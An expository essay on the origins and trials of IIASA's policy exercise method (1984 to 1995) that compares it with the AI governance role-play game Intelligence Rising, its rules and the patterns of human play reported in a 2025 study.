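# IIASA policy exercises and the strategy games of AI governance

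## How the policy exercise was designed at IIASA, 1984 to 1986

A policy exercise is a prepared workshop in which policy makers and scientists work together through scenarios of the long-term future, inventing and testing policies without making any official decision. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Laxenburg near Vienna, developed it in the mid-1980s for environmental problems that unfold over decades and cross many borders. Since 2017, researchers in AI governance have built role-playing games with a similar structure. The best documented is Intelligence Rising. Knowing what the IIASA method consisted of and where its parts came from helps to determine whether these games derive from it or only resemble it.

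In the early 1980s, IIASA's members were scientific academies and similar bodies from 17 countries on both sides of the Cold War. In 1984 the institute began a project on the "ecologically sustainable development of the biosphere" to identify the most threatening interactions between economic development and the environment, and the technologies and institutions that could deal with them. According to IIASA's *Sustainable Development*, the institute commissioned 16 essays for the project, which scientists and policy advisers from 16 countries reviewed at a workshop. *Sustainable Development of the Biosphere* (Clark and Munn 1986) contains the results, with commentaries.

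One chapter dealt with method. William Clark, who was preparing the project, wanted a review of methods for combining complex but incomplete science for use in policy. Garry Brewer, a policy scholar who had co-written a critical study of military gaming, examined the existing methods and concluded that the project needed a new one, which he called a policy exercise. R. E. Munn, the head of IIASA's environment programme, wrote in his foreword to Ferenc Toth's *Practicing the Future. Part 2* (1988) that Brewer and Clark conceived the idea in 1984 and that Toth designed an operational version in 1985 and 1986.

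Toth (1986), in *Practicing the Future*, also credits five members of IIASA's summer programme for young scientists, who made the first attempt at a procedure in 1985. More ideas came from meetings that September with six people, including Brewer and Thomas Schelling, the economist famous for his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence. Toth does not say which ideas were Schelling's, so the meetings are evidence of contact with Cold War strategic thought but of little else.

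### The complaint against models and committees

Large computer models and committees of experts were the two usual ways of summing up science for governments. Toth argues that the models were hard to trust. After the global modelling boom of the 1970s, he says, modellers had taken over thinking about the future, while judgement and practical experience fell behind. The models needed so much data that people entered figures they knew were wrong. The intended users could no longer understand or check the models, and were therefore unlikely to use them.

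Toth (1988) says much less about committees. In *Policy Exercises*, a pair of journal articles, he judges that the existing methods had often failed in studies covering 30 to 100 years and areas ranging from several countries to the whole world. He gives no example of a committee that failed.

Toth quotes Clark as saying that scientists and policy people were increasingly unhappy that they could talk to each other only through "stultifying layers of reports and bureaucracy" or in guarded public encounters. Clark also expected little from another attempt to predict the environmental effects of development, and wanted instead to identify policies that would make those effects less threatening.

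Brewer objected to prediction itself, at least as he explained his view two decades later. In *Inventing the future*, Brewer (2007) writes that a predictive scenario assumes that past trends will continue and that the systems behind them will not change. That may hold for the laws of physics, but people change their intentions and institutions over decades. He therefore preferred to use scenarios for discovery, with players asking "what if?" and looking for paths that nobody had considered. The essay is about climate and energy modelling, so it is better evidence of his settled view than of his exact reasoning in 1984.

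Toth wanted the policy exercise to complement models, not replace them, and his design still included small models.

### What Brewer defined and what Toth borrowed

Toth quotes Brewer's 1986 definition of a policy exercise and used it as his guide. Brewer defined the exercise as a deliberate procedure in which a group clarifies its goals, invents strategic alternatives and evaluates them against the values at stake. It prepares people to take part in official decisions, but its results are not binding. Brewer expected people with decision authority to join only occasionally, mainly so that the analysts could learn how matters looked from a decision maker's position.

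Toth defines the policy exercise as an interface between academics and policy makers that brings together knowledge from several sciences and assesses it in light of a practical management problem. The policy makers supply the main policy ideas and are also the most important clients. A session played entirely by researchers could therefore meet Brewer's definition but not Toth's.

The procedure had three acknowledged sources. Brewer traced its roots to one of them, the free-form game, in which teams respond to a scenario with any action they choose to propose, and people rather than fixed rules judge the results. Planners first developed such games for military and diplomatic crises, where political and social factors mattered but nobody could quantify them. The games let officials try out ideas before they needed them. Brewer later credited war games with helping people study poorly understood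 processes of change and poorly understood dealings between institutions, admitting many kinds of expertise, and preparing players for later responsibility. He added that much of the learning comes from detailed criticism after play, which is rare in computer-based studies.

The operational game was the second source. It has set goals, rules and procedures, and its designers usually build it to teach or to study a known system. Several components of Toth's policy exercise have counterparts in operational games. His facilitator, the person who runs the session, resembles a game's director, and his founding document serves the same purpose as a game designer's concept report. After the first trials, Toth explained one large difference. An operational game usually carries a message from designer to player, so the designer can test whether the player understands it, and designers were expected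 to do ten test runs before calling a game complete. Any message from a policy exercise should emerge from the participants. That makes success harder to define, and Toth thought this ten-run rule inappropriate.

The third source was adaptive environmental assessment and management, a method developed at IIASA and the University of British Columbia by a team under the ecologist C. S. Holling. A small group of modellers works on one management problem over a long period and holds a series of workshops with experts and people who have a stake in the outcome. Together they build a simple computer simulation, which is partly a pretext for focusing the discussion and helping participants understand each other's views. By 1979 the developers had analysed more than 30 problems, from tourism in the Austrian Alps to Canadian fisheries. Nicholas Sonntag, commenting on Brewer's chapter, proposed a hybrid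 of this approach and free-form gaming, and Toth set out to build one. Clark had co-written the 1978 book on the method, *Adaptive environmental assessment and management*, with Holling, Bazykin and other colleagues.

Open-ended moves and a panel of experts to judge them are not in themselves evidence that a later game drew on IIASA's policy exercise, because IIASA took both features from military gaming.

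### Months of preparation

Much of the difference between a policy exercise and a tabletop exercise (a discussion-based simulation that usually lasts a few hours) is in the preparation. Toth allowed 4 to 10 months for preparation in 1986, and 3 to 10 months in the 1988 articles.

A chair, who is a respected scientist with a broad view of the subject, and a coordinator who knows the method start by writing a problem statement. It defines what the exercise is about and what it should produce, keeps later contributors on topic, and provides the criteria for evaluation at the end. The chair and coordinator then choose the three to five most important disciplines, invite one expert from each, and add two or three people from the policy side. These 7 to 10 people form the core group. Most of them later sit on the control team, the experts who judge the consequences of the players' policies and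 update the scenario.

At its first meeting, which lasts two or three days, the core group begins to survey where scientists agree and disagree. It also has to establish which organisations formulate policy in real life, who puts pressure on them, and whether anyone can give commands. The answers determine how many policy teams the game needs. A policy team consists of players who hold decision-making roles and submit policies each round. Where companies, regions or nations compete or barely coordinate, each has its own team. Where they already work together, one team is enough. In an exercise on forestry, for instance, the players might be the chief executives of a typical company from each region. The core group also commissions technical papers on topics such as how far a given technology cuts emissions and what it costs. Both the policy teams and the control team that evaluates their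 policies use these papers as the rules of the game.

Toth considered writing the scenarios at least as important as the workshop. Scenario specialists lead the writing, with help from two or three of the people who will later play. He also suggested inviting one or two people who know little of science or policy but have startling ideas, such as science fiction writers. Surprise was a concern throughout the programme, and Munn gave it a section in *Environmental Prospects for the Next Century*. Toth cared less about how likely a particular surprise was than about finding policies that would survive it and other shocks. Yet the 1988 articles also warn that players will not waste time on a situation they find absurd, which limits how surprising the scenarios can be.

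The players receive a loose-leaf manual in instalments, because operators of earlier games had found that people who are impatient to start do not read even a six-page role description carefully. Before the halfway point of the preparations, a member of the core group visits each player's office for an interview of two to three hours, ideally in two sittings on the same day so that the interviewer can check the notes in between. The interviewer asks which parts of the problem matter most to the player's organisation, how these relate to the other parties' concerns, and what data or models the player wants at the workshop. The core group then revises the scenarios at a second meeting and writes to every player to explain which suggestions it accepted, which it rejected, and why.

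All this takes a lot of senior people's time. Toth justified it on the grounds that players who have helped build an exercise are less likely to cancel or to arrive expecting something different.

### One round of play

The workshop itself takes 3 to 5 days in the 1986 design. After the introductions the teams rehearse on a simple scenario with no surprises, using ready-made moves, a move being whatever a team decides to do in its turn. Then the real sessions start. Each scenario covers a long stretch of future time, and the organisers divide it into four or five equal periods. The length of a period follows something real in the sector, such as an investment cycle. A round is the set of steps that takes the teams through one period. With the commonest kind of scenario it runs as follows:

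1. The facilitator or a member of the control team summarises the scenario in about five minutes. The players have already read it.
2. Each policy team works out its policies for the period, to a deadline. The team may question the experts on the control team, who explain the problem, avoid giving policy advice, and keep a record of what players ask. Teams may also coordinate with each other.
3. Each team submits its move. Quantities go on a form like a spreadsheet, and the team explains the rest in writing or aloud.
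4. The control team works out the consequences, rewrites the scenario and fixes the state of the world for the start of the next period. At the same time the policy teams reveal their moves to each other and, with the facilitator leading, make their own forecast of what those moves will bring about.
5. Both groups present their assessments and everyone discusses the differences. If these are large, the control team may change its ruling.
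6. The next round begins from the agreed state of the world.

The control team decides what happens in the game world as a result of the players' actions, a task gamers call adjudication. Toth thought it the most critical step of the workshop and the hardest to prepare. Players lose interest if the control team ignores their actions or its ruling seems implausible, and nobody can anticipate everything a good team will propose. He suggested using small models to check the numbers for consistency, having experts work separately on their own fields before combining their findings, and letting each policy team send a delegate to make sure the control team has not misread its intentions.

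The double forecast in step 4 lets the organisers compare how a group of experts and a group of policy makers see the same situation, provided that both report on the same indicators. Toth remarks that if the two forecasts agreed exactly, the exercise would teach little about the difference in perspective. A disagreement does not show which group is right, since nobody can check the effects of an imaginary policy thirty years ahead. Toth also wants the two groups to agree on one state of the world before play continues, and the pressure to agree could hide the differences that the forecasts reveal.

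Debriefing follows the last session. Participants assess what happened and how it bears on the real problem, in a discussion that Toth wanted to last at least as long as a full scenario session. They explain the thinking behind their policies, consider what else they might have done, and say whether the experience was useful and what they think will change because of it. They also criticise the organisation. The final item is an evening at a Heuriger, an Austrian wine tavern. Toth meant this seriously, because after days of open criticism some participants would be fed up with everybody and everything.

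The core group stays on to evaluate each element and decide whether to run another cycle. It relies largely on its own observations and the participants' opinions. The answers about what will change are predictions made on the last day, and the procedure includes no later check on whether they were right.

### Four kinds of scenario

Toth began with four scenario types and expected to drop any that failed. All of them opened with a short, uneventful history from the present to the start of play, to distance participants from the disputes of the day.

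In the first type, the players receive conflicting forecasts for the whole period. Some experts warn of one development and give its probability, while others expect something different and worse. The control team later decides what happens, based on the forecasts and the players' moves. The players therefore have some warning of shocks, although the kind and size may differ greatly from what anyone projected. Players are meant to learn resilience, because a policy that prepares for one forecast may fail under another. Toth thought this type was the most suitable for exercises that connect research with policy.

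The second type gives players detailed data on the past and a full description of the present, but no projections. The writers may hide signs of a coming surprise in the data. Because so much depends on the moves, they also prepare "shadow" scenarios for a probable response and two extreme ones, which the control team can combine during play. Toth expected players to do much worse here than with forecasts, even when the shocks were milder. This type is meant to teach players about the trade-off between short-term and long-term gains, and how badly expectations drawn from past data can fit what follows.

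The third type is an inherited crisis. The scenario is a "future history" of the first half of the period, which ends in chaos, and the players must manage the result as policy makers of a later generation. Every earlier decision must look reasonable given what people knew at the time, but each one narrows the choices that follow until no good policy remains. This shows players how a crisis can arise without stupidity or natural disaster. Toth proposed only two rounds for this type because he was unsure how long it would hold the players' attention.

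The fourth type also presents a crisis, but the players must write the history that led to it. They mark the turning points, invent the policies that led there, and then work out what other policies would have done. Toth compared it to chess in which a player may take back moves and guess again how the opponent would reply. The exercise favours robust policies, because a policy that works only if some outside event does not occur is not a success. The futures also show the organisers what the policy makers who wrote them fear and how much room for action they believe they have. Toth rated this type the hardest for participants. Trials with students in the summer of 1986, on the future of Europe's forests, led him to add two more types.

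### When to use it, and what it was not for

In a 1988 working paper, Toth specified more exactly when the method was appropriate. He described a complex, ill-structured problem on which scientists and policy makers need a forum. No single authority can decide the matter. Many actors operate independently, often with conflicting interests, and strong outside forces affect them all. Some of the science is solid but scattered through the literature or hard to extract from complex models, some is important but uncertain, and some is missing because no researcher realised that policy makers would need it.

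Toth recommends other tools for other situations: executive reports or teaching games for spreading research results, decision-support software where a decision is due and the data exist, negotiation analysis for open conflicts of interest, and an ordinary conference for a dispute among scientists. If organisers bring policy people together without the long preparatory exchange of reviews, comments and interviews, he considers the event a different kind of workshop rather than a policy exercise.

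Toth hoped the policy exercise would give participants a better-structured view of the problem and produce a list of the places where research or institutions fell short. It was not a forecasting method, even in the conditional form of "if this, then that". He also did not intend it to produce policy recommendations, least of all for a continent or the globe, where no legitimate authority existed to carry them out. According to the 1988 articles, it would be a serious mistake to turn the workshop into a negotiating game, and worse to try to negotiate real treaties there.

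He was not entirely consistent about recommendations. The 1988 working paper lists a "Cabinet Briefing Document" among the products of an exercise and says the documents should capture the recommendations that emerge from it.

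## What the trials produced, 1986 to the 2000s

Toth tried out his design at IIASA in the summer of 1986, in an exercise on the future of Europe's forests. Trees were showing signs of damage across the continent, many people blamed air pollution, and the institute's Forest Study was looking for policies that would hold up over the next 30 to 50 years. About 15 graduate students took part. Nine played policy makers in three teams of three, one each for Eastern Europe, the Nordic countries and the rest of Western Europe. In each team, one student spoke for the government, one for the forest industry and one for environmental groups. Whole regions proved too varied to manage, so the teams later took Czechoslovakia, Sweden and West Germany instead.

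The organisers planned three ten-year rounds covering 1990 to 2020, but some runs stopped early. Duinker, Nilsson and Toth recall in *Testing the "Policy Exercise" in Studies of Europe's Forest Sector* (1993) that the organisers used the students for only about half of the planned sessions and spent much of the remaining time redesigning the procedure. Toth admits that the havoc in the meeting room was sometimes embarrassing.

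He blamed it mostly on the lack of preparation. His design called for months of interviews and revisions, but these had shrunk to a short briefing. The first scenario was a four-page overview of three possible disturbances, with no figures on forests, technology or money, and the teams could not make effective policies from it. For the next run the organisers added some 30 pages of statistics, which overwhelmed the players. Toth concluded that organisers should ask players in advance what they want to know and supply everything else on request. The players also had no consistent set of indicators, so they could not tell what a policy had changed from one round to the next. They had no budgets either, and faced no penalty for a rash decision.

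Toth wanted roles to stay close to the players' real jobs. If the organisers invent a player's goals, he argued, the player will either find them irrelevant or mix them up with real ones, and either way the result has little bearing on the actual problem. Players could still try a different role or set of rules for a session, as long as everyone knew about the change.

The students also made Toth doubtful about rehearsing with stand-ins. An exercise that goes well with officials' assistants, the natural people to test it on, may still fail with the officials themselves, because the two groups want different things from it and judge it by different standards. Toth describes a senior policy maker as someone who knows where he wants to get and asks for his options, while his staff are used to working the options out.

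The organisers learned little from the scenario in which players write the history leading to a crisis, and Toth attributed this to the students' inexperience. He thought it would work better during preparation, as a way for officials to describe their fears for the organisers to use. The trials also led to two new types of scenario. In one, players receive a complete "future history" written as if from the end of the period, mark the points where another policy would have changed its course, and rewrite it several times. In the other, five years of scenario time pass in 30 to 60 minutes, whether or not the players have decided what to do. It is meant to teach them to notice bad trends early, before they require drastic measures.

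Toth's conclusion was that organisers needed many more trial runs before they could invite real policy makers to a full exercise.

### Four more attempts with the forests

The Forest Study held four more workshops in the next two years. For the first, the organisers invited only one player, a former president of a Swedish forest company who had also directed the Swedish Forest Service. He ran his old firm through two decades of a detailed scenario, which three researchers updated as he played. Duinker and colleagues were enthusiastic because he gave them definite policies, where the students had given them generalities. But they also noticed that a company might survive every round however badly Europe's forests were doing, in which case they would learn nothing from its success about the problem under study.

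The next trial involved two analysts from the secretariat of a United Nations timber committee. The organisers put the scenario together on a train the day before, and both sides stayed too general to produce much.

The fourth workshop, in Uppsala, used students again, this time successfully. About 15 final-year forestry students played Britain, France, West Germany and the European Economic Community. They had about a week to prepare, knew the industry, and could talk among themselves in Swedish. Duinker and colleagues found their imitation of policy makers fairly credible. A test can therefore work with stand-ins, and some of the problems in 1986 probably came from weak preparation and the use of English, a foreign language for most of the earlier students. The Uppsala students mainly complained that they could not see how their decisions had led to the results they were given.

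Eight senior people, mostly from the study's own advisory committee, took part in the last workshop, but only two were policy makers. The organisers stopped after two of the three planned rounds, partly because the participants were tiring of the format. They called the workshop an unqualified success as a test of procedure, but said that its substance was "nothing new under the sun" and that they had heard every policy message before. Support for further work did not arrive in time. The study only ever ran test exercises, and it ended with no insights into forest policy to report from any of the five workshops.

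Some colleagues at IIASA complained that the approach took too much of the analysts' time, produced little that anyone could publish quickly, and favoured talkative people, native English speakers and a North American way of looking at policy. Duinker and colleagues replied that good design and facilitation could correct the biases, and that a method with such ambitious aims was bound to be demanding. They may have been right, but the five workshops had produced no substantive finding to support their case.

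### The climate exercise of July 1995

Edward Parson, a Harvard policy scholar working at IIASA, ran a policy exercise there on climate change from 27 to 29 July 1995. It was directly linked to the earlier work through Clark and Schelling, who advised on the design, and Toth, who led the debriefing. In *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise*, Parson (1996) calls it a test run meant mainly to find out what the method could do.

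The 25 participants came from 16 countries and included government officials, staff of international and campaigning organisations, academics and people from industry. Seven were IIASA researchers. The participants formed four teams, which played the senior leadership of the European Union, the United States, Russia and China. None was Chinese or Russian, which limits what can be inferred from the actions of the "China" and "Russia" teams.

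Each day centred on an imaginary conference of the parties to the 1992 climate convention. Thursday's was set in St Petersburg in 2005 and Friday's in Beijing in 2020. The teams wrote short proposals in the morning, defended them in front of everyone after lunch, and negotiated for the rest of the afternoon. By evening they had to hand in whatever they had agreed, along with a candid instruction from each team to its own officials. Every team had a computer running Minicam, a model that turns assumptions about population, growth, technology and energy taxes into projections of emissions, warming and economic damage in nine world regions.

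#### Targets or review

In Thursday's scenario, most rich countries had missed their emission targets. The EU team concluded that the targets should be tougher and backed by penalties. It proposed cutting emissions to 10 per cent below their 1990 level by 2010 and 25 per cent below by 2025. The US team wanted to abandon binding targets. It proposed a small voluntary body, modelled on the NATO Council, whose members would present their own policies and let the other members' ministers criticize them in detail.

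The Americans argued that governments set targets years ahead without knowing what the cuts will cost, that nobody can judge their performance until the date has passed, and that clever definitions can hide a failure. They added that an alarmed public will push governments into promises they cannot keep, and that targets will not motivate anyone because every government expects most of the others to miss. The Europeans answered that a target is simple enough for critics at home to follow, and that a review without one has no standard for judging a laggard. They also argued that ministers who all expect to be embarrassed some day will go easy on one another, and gave the G7 summits as an example.

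Over the afternoon each side grudgingly accepted the other's criticism, and they agreed that a working system needs both goals and review. They did not discuss how to combine the two. They made no progress on sanctions, and the subject became so delicate that they would not let their rapporteur report their disagreement.

Overnight Parson wrote the American idea into Friday's scenario as a "Climate Club" of rich countries operating outside the convention. The proposal had won wide support because it got around a deadlock. Poor countries wanted strict obligations for the rich but feared that strict monitoring would one day apply to them too, and rich countries did not want policing by governments that had promised nothing themselves. Friday's play did not test whether a club would cut emissions, because the scenario stipulated that emissions growth in rich countries had slowed and left open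 whether the club was the reason.

#### What China asked for

On Friday the teams swapped roles, the US with China and the EU with Russia. The new US team opposed binding targets and sanctions, as the previous team had. This suggests that the positions came more from the roles, and from what everyone already believed about these countries, than from the individual players.

The Chinese team made the boldest proposal of the exercise, inviting other countries to invest 1 to 1.5 trillion dollars over 20 years in modernising and expanding Chinese industry, roughly 0.25 to 0.5 per cent of the rich countries' GDP. The team insisted that this would be a purchase of cheap emission cuts, not aid. China would take on no target of its own. All the teams recognised that striking such a deal country by country would end the convention's role as a serious means of making climate policy.

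The US team had offered a fund of 1 billion dollars to match private investment in developing countries. In the last minutes of the day, the negotiators settled on 9 billion over a three-year pilot, for China or any other developing country. That came to 3 billion dollars a year of public money, whereas China had asked for 50 to 75 billion a year in total investment. The US and EU also agreed to cut their own emissions by an average of 1 per cent a year for 15 years. This is arithmetically the same as a target for the final year, but the players preferred it because others could see early on whether a country was falling behind.

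#### Parson's verdict

Parson judged the exercise a mixed success. It produced few new ideas, and he considered the three best (the club, the average rate of reduction and the matching fund) modest contributions. He valued the arguments more, and thought they came out more sharply than in the real policy debate of the time. He also found it plausible that targets and review need each other outside the game, as they had in it. This is one organiser's opinion of his own event, though he criticises it elsewhere.

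He had wanted the participants to look decades ahead, negotiate, and work out how to carry out an agreement. Negotiation displaced the other two tasks. The teams spent their time drafting text, moving between rooms and deciding whom to talk to next, and rarely thought more than about 15 years ahead.

Nobody made much use of the model on Thursday. On Friday three teams ran it, two of them to show that somebody else was the main source of the problem. Access was also limited, because the student assistants were often typing up notes on their team's only computer. The Chinese team, by contrast, tried hard to find out from the model how much climate change would hurt China. The model gave the damage as a single figure, calculated with a formula the players could not inspect. The team did not believe the figure, decided that they did not care very much about climate change, and drew up their trillion-dollar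 proposal on that basis. Parson took this as a criticism of the model, and it is one of the more useful results of the three days, because the model was meant to inform decisions and failed the only team that seriously tried to use it that way.

In the Friday scenario, the European public was also panicking, because a run of very cold winters and a warning from three oceanographers had convinced them that a new little ice age was coming. The European players did not panic, reasoning that Europe was rich and could adapt. Parson calls this part of the design a clear failure, because the scenario described a crisis but the exercise gave the players no urgent news, no immediate action to take and nothing to lose by waiting. He also wonders whether the players were right, and climate change can never be a crisis in the ordinary sense. One team's response in one afternoon is weak evidence for such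 a broad claim, and the design flaw he describes explains that response well enough.

Other shortcomings came from steps left out of the design. Participants received the scenarios a week in advance and had no part in writing them, so most knew only their own team's material. Parson had not used a control team because he believed detailed scenarios would make one unnecessary. Afterwards, he thought a control team could have kept the afternoons on track and written a tougher scenario for Friday. He had also dropped an early plan to have the players make the same decisions twice under different conditions, so nobody could tell which results came from the problem and which from the particular people and story.

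### How the scenario compares with events

The years that Parson imagined are now past, so readers can check his two scenarios against what happened.

| Subject | In the scenarios | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Sets targets for 2010 and 2020 with no means of carrying them out | Set binding targets for 2008 to 2012, with emissions trading and credits for projects abroad |
| United States | Loses interest when a new administration arrives in 1997 | Signed in 1998 and never ratified; a new administration rejected the protocol in 2001 |
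| EU enlargement | Six new members in 2002 | Ten new members in 2004 |
| China by 2020 | Economy four times its 1990 size, government's hold on power shaky | Economy more than ten times its 1990 size, Communist Party firmly in control |
| Clean technology by 2020 | Costs fall less than people had hoped | The cost of solar power fell by more than 80 per cent in the 2010s |
| Bringing in developing countries | The great question of the 2020 conference | The Paris Agreement covered them in 2015; a pandemic postponed the 2020 conference |

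As in the scenario, a treaty made at Kyoto disappointed, and a change of government in Washington ended American interest. But the treaty's name and date are not evidence of foresight, because when Parson's report appeared in August 1996, governments had already scheduled the 1997 meeting in Kyoto and were negotiating towards a possible protocol. American interest ended four years later than in the scenario, and one of the main reasons was that the protocol set no targets for China and other developing countries. In the scenario, that dispute hardly matters in 2005 and becomes urgent only in 2020.

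The players' moves match events no better. In the exercise, the EU proposed a global emissions trading system and the US rejected it, whereas at Kyoto the US insisted on trading and European governments distrusted it. The EU then opened its own carbon market in 2005, so a sympathetic reader could count the same episode as a correct forecast. The Russian players ignored an idea planted for their benefit, which would have turned the collapse of Soviet industry into emission credits. Russia came out of Kyoto with a large surplus of allowances because of that collapse. Parson decided afterwards that Russia had been the wrong country to include, at least for an exercise looking beyond the next 10 to 20 years. Within ten years, Russia's ratification had brought the protocol into force.

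The Paris Agreement partly resembles the compromise the US and EU teams reached on that Thursday, since each country sets its own goal and submits to review. But it is nearly universal and belongs to the convention, whereas the club was small and outside it. The agreement more closely matches the idea that governments should be free to promise different kinds of things, such as a level of emissions, a trend or a set of policies. No player came up with that idea. It was one of seven views on commitments that Parson had listed in the briefing book, and with that many, one was likely to resemble whatever governments did twenty years later.

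A fair test of foresight would require writing down expectations beforehand, with probabilities, and then counting both hits and misses. Parson never attempted one, having excluded prediction from his goals at the start. He also deliberately kept wars, depressions and plagues out of the scenarios so that climate would stay on the agenda. Most of the arguments participants made were already current in 1995, and some would have appeared in later treaties even without the game.

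### Other exercises and another use of the name

The method spread a little. *The challenges of sustainable development in a greenhouse world* (Bernard, Jager and colleagues, 1991) reports on a six-day policy exercise held at Bad Bleiberg, Austria, in September 1990. The Stockholm Environment Institute published the report, and Nicholas Sonntag, who had first suggested combining free-form gaming with Holling's workshops, was a co-author. According to Parson, the exercise's organisers developed the scenarios with some of the participants over several months, as Toth did in work published in 1992, and Parson wished he had done the same. In 1994 Toth gave the International Simulation and Gaming Association a paper on the first ten years of policy exercises. Parson's companion paper, *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), concedes that the few exercises on global environmental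 problems had been expensive and difficult, and that their insights were real but modest. He thought the method worth pursuing anyway, because models and expert panels left important questions unanswered.

By the 2000s the term "policy exercise" was also used in management. Richard Duke and Jac Geurts, two gaming scholars, treat it as a synonym for "policy game" in a book whose introduction Rozenberg Quarterly published as *Policy Games for Strategic Management*. Like the earlier exercises, the ones they describe involve long preparation, then a workshop in which experts work through scenarios from several points of view. One of their cases, on the Great Lakes, involved about a hundred policy makers and close to a thousand variables. Another helped a Dutch university hospital whose 11 divisions were each looking after their own interests.

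The purpose had changed, however. Toth designed his exercise for problems that no single authority can settle, and meant it to prepare people for official decisions rather than to produce those decisions. Duke and Geurts write for organisations that have a board and a decision to make, and they want participants to leave with a consensus and a commitment to act on it. They may have learned the term through Toth, who published in the gaming journals and spoke at the profession's meetings, but their short history of policy gaming covers chess and German war games and does not mention IIASA.

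## AI governance games and their debt to the earlier method, 2017 to 2026

The game Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as an improvised role-play between Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin, who was visiting from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They acted out a future with advanced AI which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, did not end well. Avin developed the idea over the next two years with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

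The early sessions were free-form games. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Players usually chose their own roles, from presidents to advocacy groups, and could attempt anything they had time for. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with a random number generator. A game ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each. The organisers asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one action in ten would be something the player gave only a 10 per cent chance of happening. In one game, three players acting as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU reached 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a basic income that kept most people content. Someone had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person at most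 tasks), and sources in the game were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe.

Such games depended heavily on the facilitator's worldview, and they differed so much that the organisers struggled to find patterns in them. In September 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day workshop and built a structured version. A second workshop followed in February 2020. The pandemic then forced the game online, with simpler rules that changed little over the next four years.

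### One turn of play

Two teams play governments, the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams first negotiate with whomever they like, then each chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. A government might try to nationalise a company, for example, or offer more visas to AI researchers. Because each team can take only two actions, it has to decide what deserves its attention.

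Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart on which earlier advances unlock later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Applications along the way create "concerns", harmful side effects that persist unless some team acts on them.

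Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. A team may keep a policy action or research project secret, in which case the facilitator tells only that team the result. Each team has a budget and scores for hard power, soft power and cyber power, which the facilitator considers when judging policy actions. Dice decide many of the other outcomes. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for every unit of talent it had put into a project. A roll also decides the US presidential election every second turn, adjusted for unrest, foreign interference and the state of the economy. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them in secret whether it will comply. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another roll determines whether the system is safe.

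In the structured version, the research half resembles an operational game, with fixed procedures and goals, while the policy half is still free-form.

### What three facilitators remembered

The main evidence on how people play comes from *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025), which covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. These included seven games each for university courses and for think tanks or charities, six each for student groups and for non-academic training courses, four for AI companies and two for insurance companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included people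 who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The list has no category for government bodies, although three games come under "other". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported in March 2025 that Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring the game to a Washington audience.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recounting the main events and ranking 11 themes by prominence. Forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For the study, Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three questions: what decision makers need to know, what keeps recurring in play, and how their own views had changed. They then met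 and sorted the answers into clusters.

For most of the games, the findings therefore rest on memories up to four years old. The three facilitators had also designed the game and compared notes throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. The authors acknowledge both problems. They mostly give frequencies in words such as "often" and "in most games".

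The pattern Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most fully is a race. When research is public, the company teams almost always compete to advance fastest. They lecture governments on the importance of safety while putting most of their own resources into capability, and try to get governments to share the cost of safety work. In almost all games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, but they also write that pausing development before that level often led to better outcomes. Both can be true because a pause can come earlier in the game, but they don't report how often teams paused.

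Espionage is almost as common. Teams steal or sabotage research, and many act in public as though they never would. Surprisingly often, one side ends up ahead in research and the other in cyber power, so the research leader can lose its secrets on the final turn.

Teams also form national blocs. The Chinese government and company players often sit at the same table and plan their moves together unprompted, whereas the US government has to win over its companies. The players were mostly European or American and felt more comfortable playing Western leaders, so the Chinese companies' obedience may reflect the players' beliefs about China. The 1995 climate exercise had a similar limitation, since its "China" team had no Chinese member.

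Agreements to slow down or to build the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually cheated. Teams about to lose the race sometimes attacked the leader, by cyber or military means and in a few games with nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories. The invasions slowed AI development but did not stop it.

Some of these patterns partly reflect the game's rules. The designers made the game so that companies outpace governments unless governments regulate or look ahead early, and players then tended to introduce policies too late.

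#### The pace of the technology

The designers made progress in the technology tree faster than their own median estimates. They wanted to leave players thinking that AI might advance faster than the players had expected. A short timeline also meant that the politics in the game would still be familiar when very powerful AI arrived. By 2025 the designers had concluded, "to our chagrin", that the faster pace was closer to events than their estimates had been.

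The designers do not compare the tree with events date by date, and they also list things the game missed. Small companies were producing the best AI systems, while the game concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft. More importantly, the designers built the pace into the game, so it was not a result of playing it. Their admission is good evidence that their earlier estimates were too slow, but it is little help in judging whether role-play helps people forecast.

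### The game beside the policy exercise

| | IIASA policy exercise | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let scientists and policy makers examine a problem together and find gaps in knowledge | Teach players about the risks of advanced AI, and explore possible futures |
| Players | Policy makers, in roles close to their real jobs | Mostly students and people in or near the AI field, as heads of government and company executives |
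| Preparation | 3 to 10 months; players help revise the scenarios | A reusable scenario and rules, with a short briefing |
| Length of play | 3 to 5 days | 4 to 5 hours |
| Future covered | Several decades | Usually 10 to 14 years |
| Adjudication | A control team of experts, whose ruling players can dispute | Usually one facilitator, using scores and dice |
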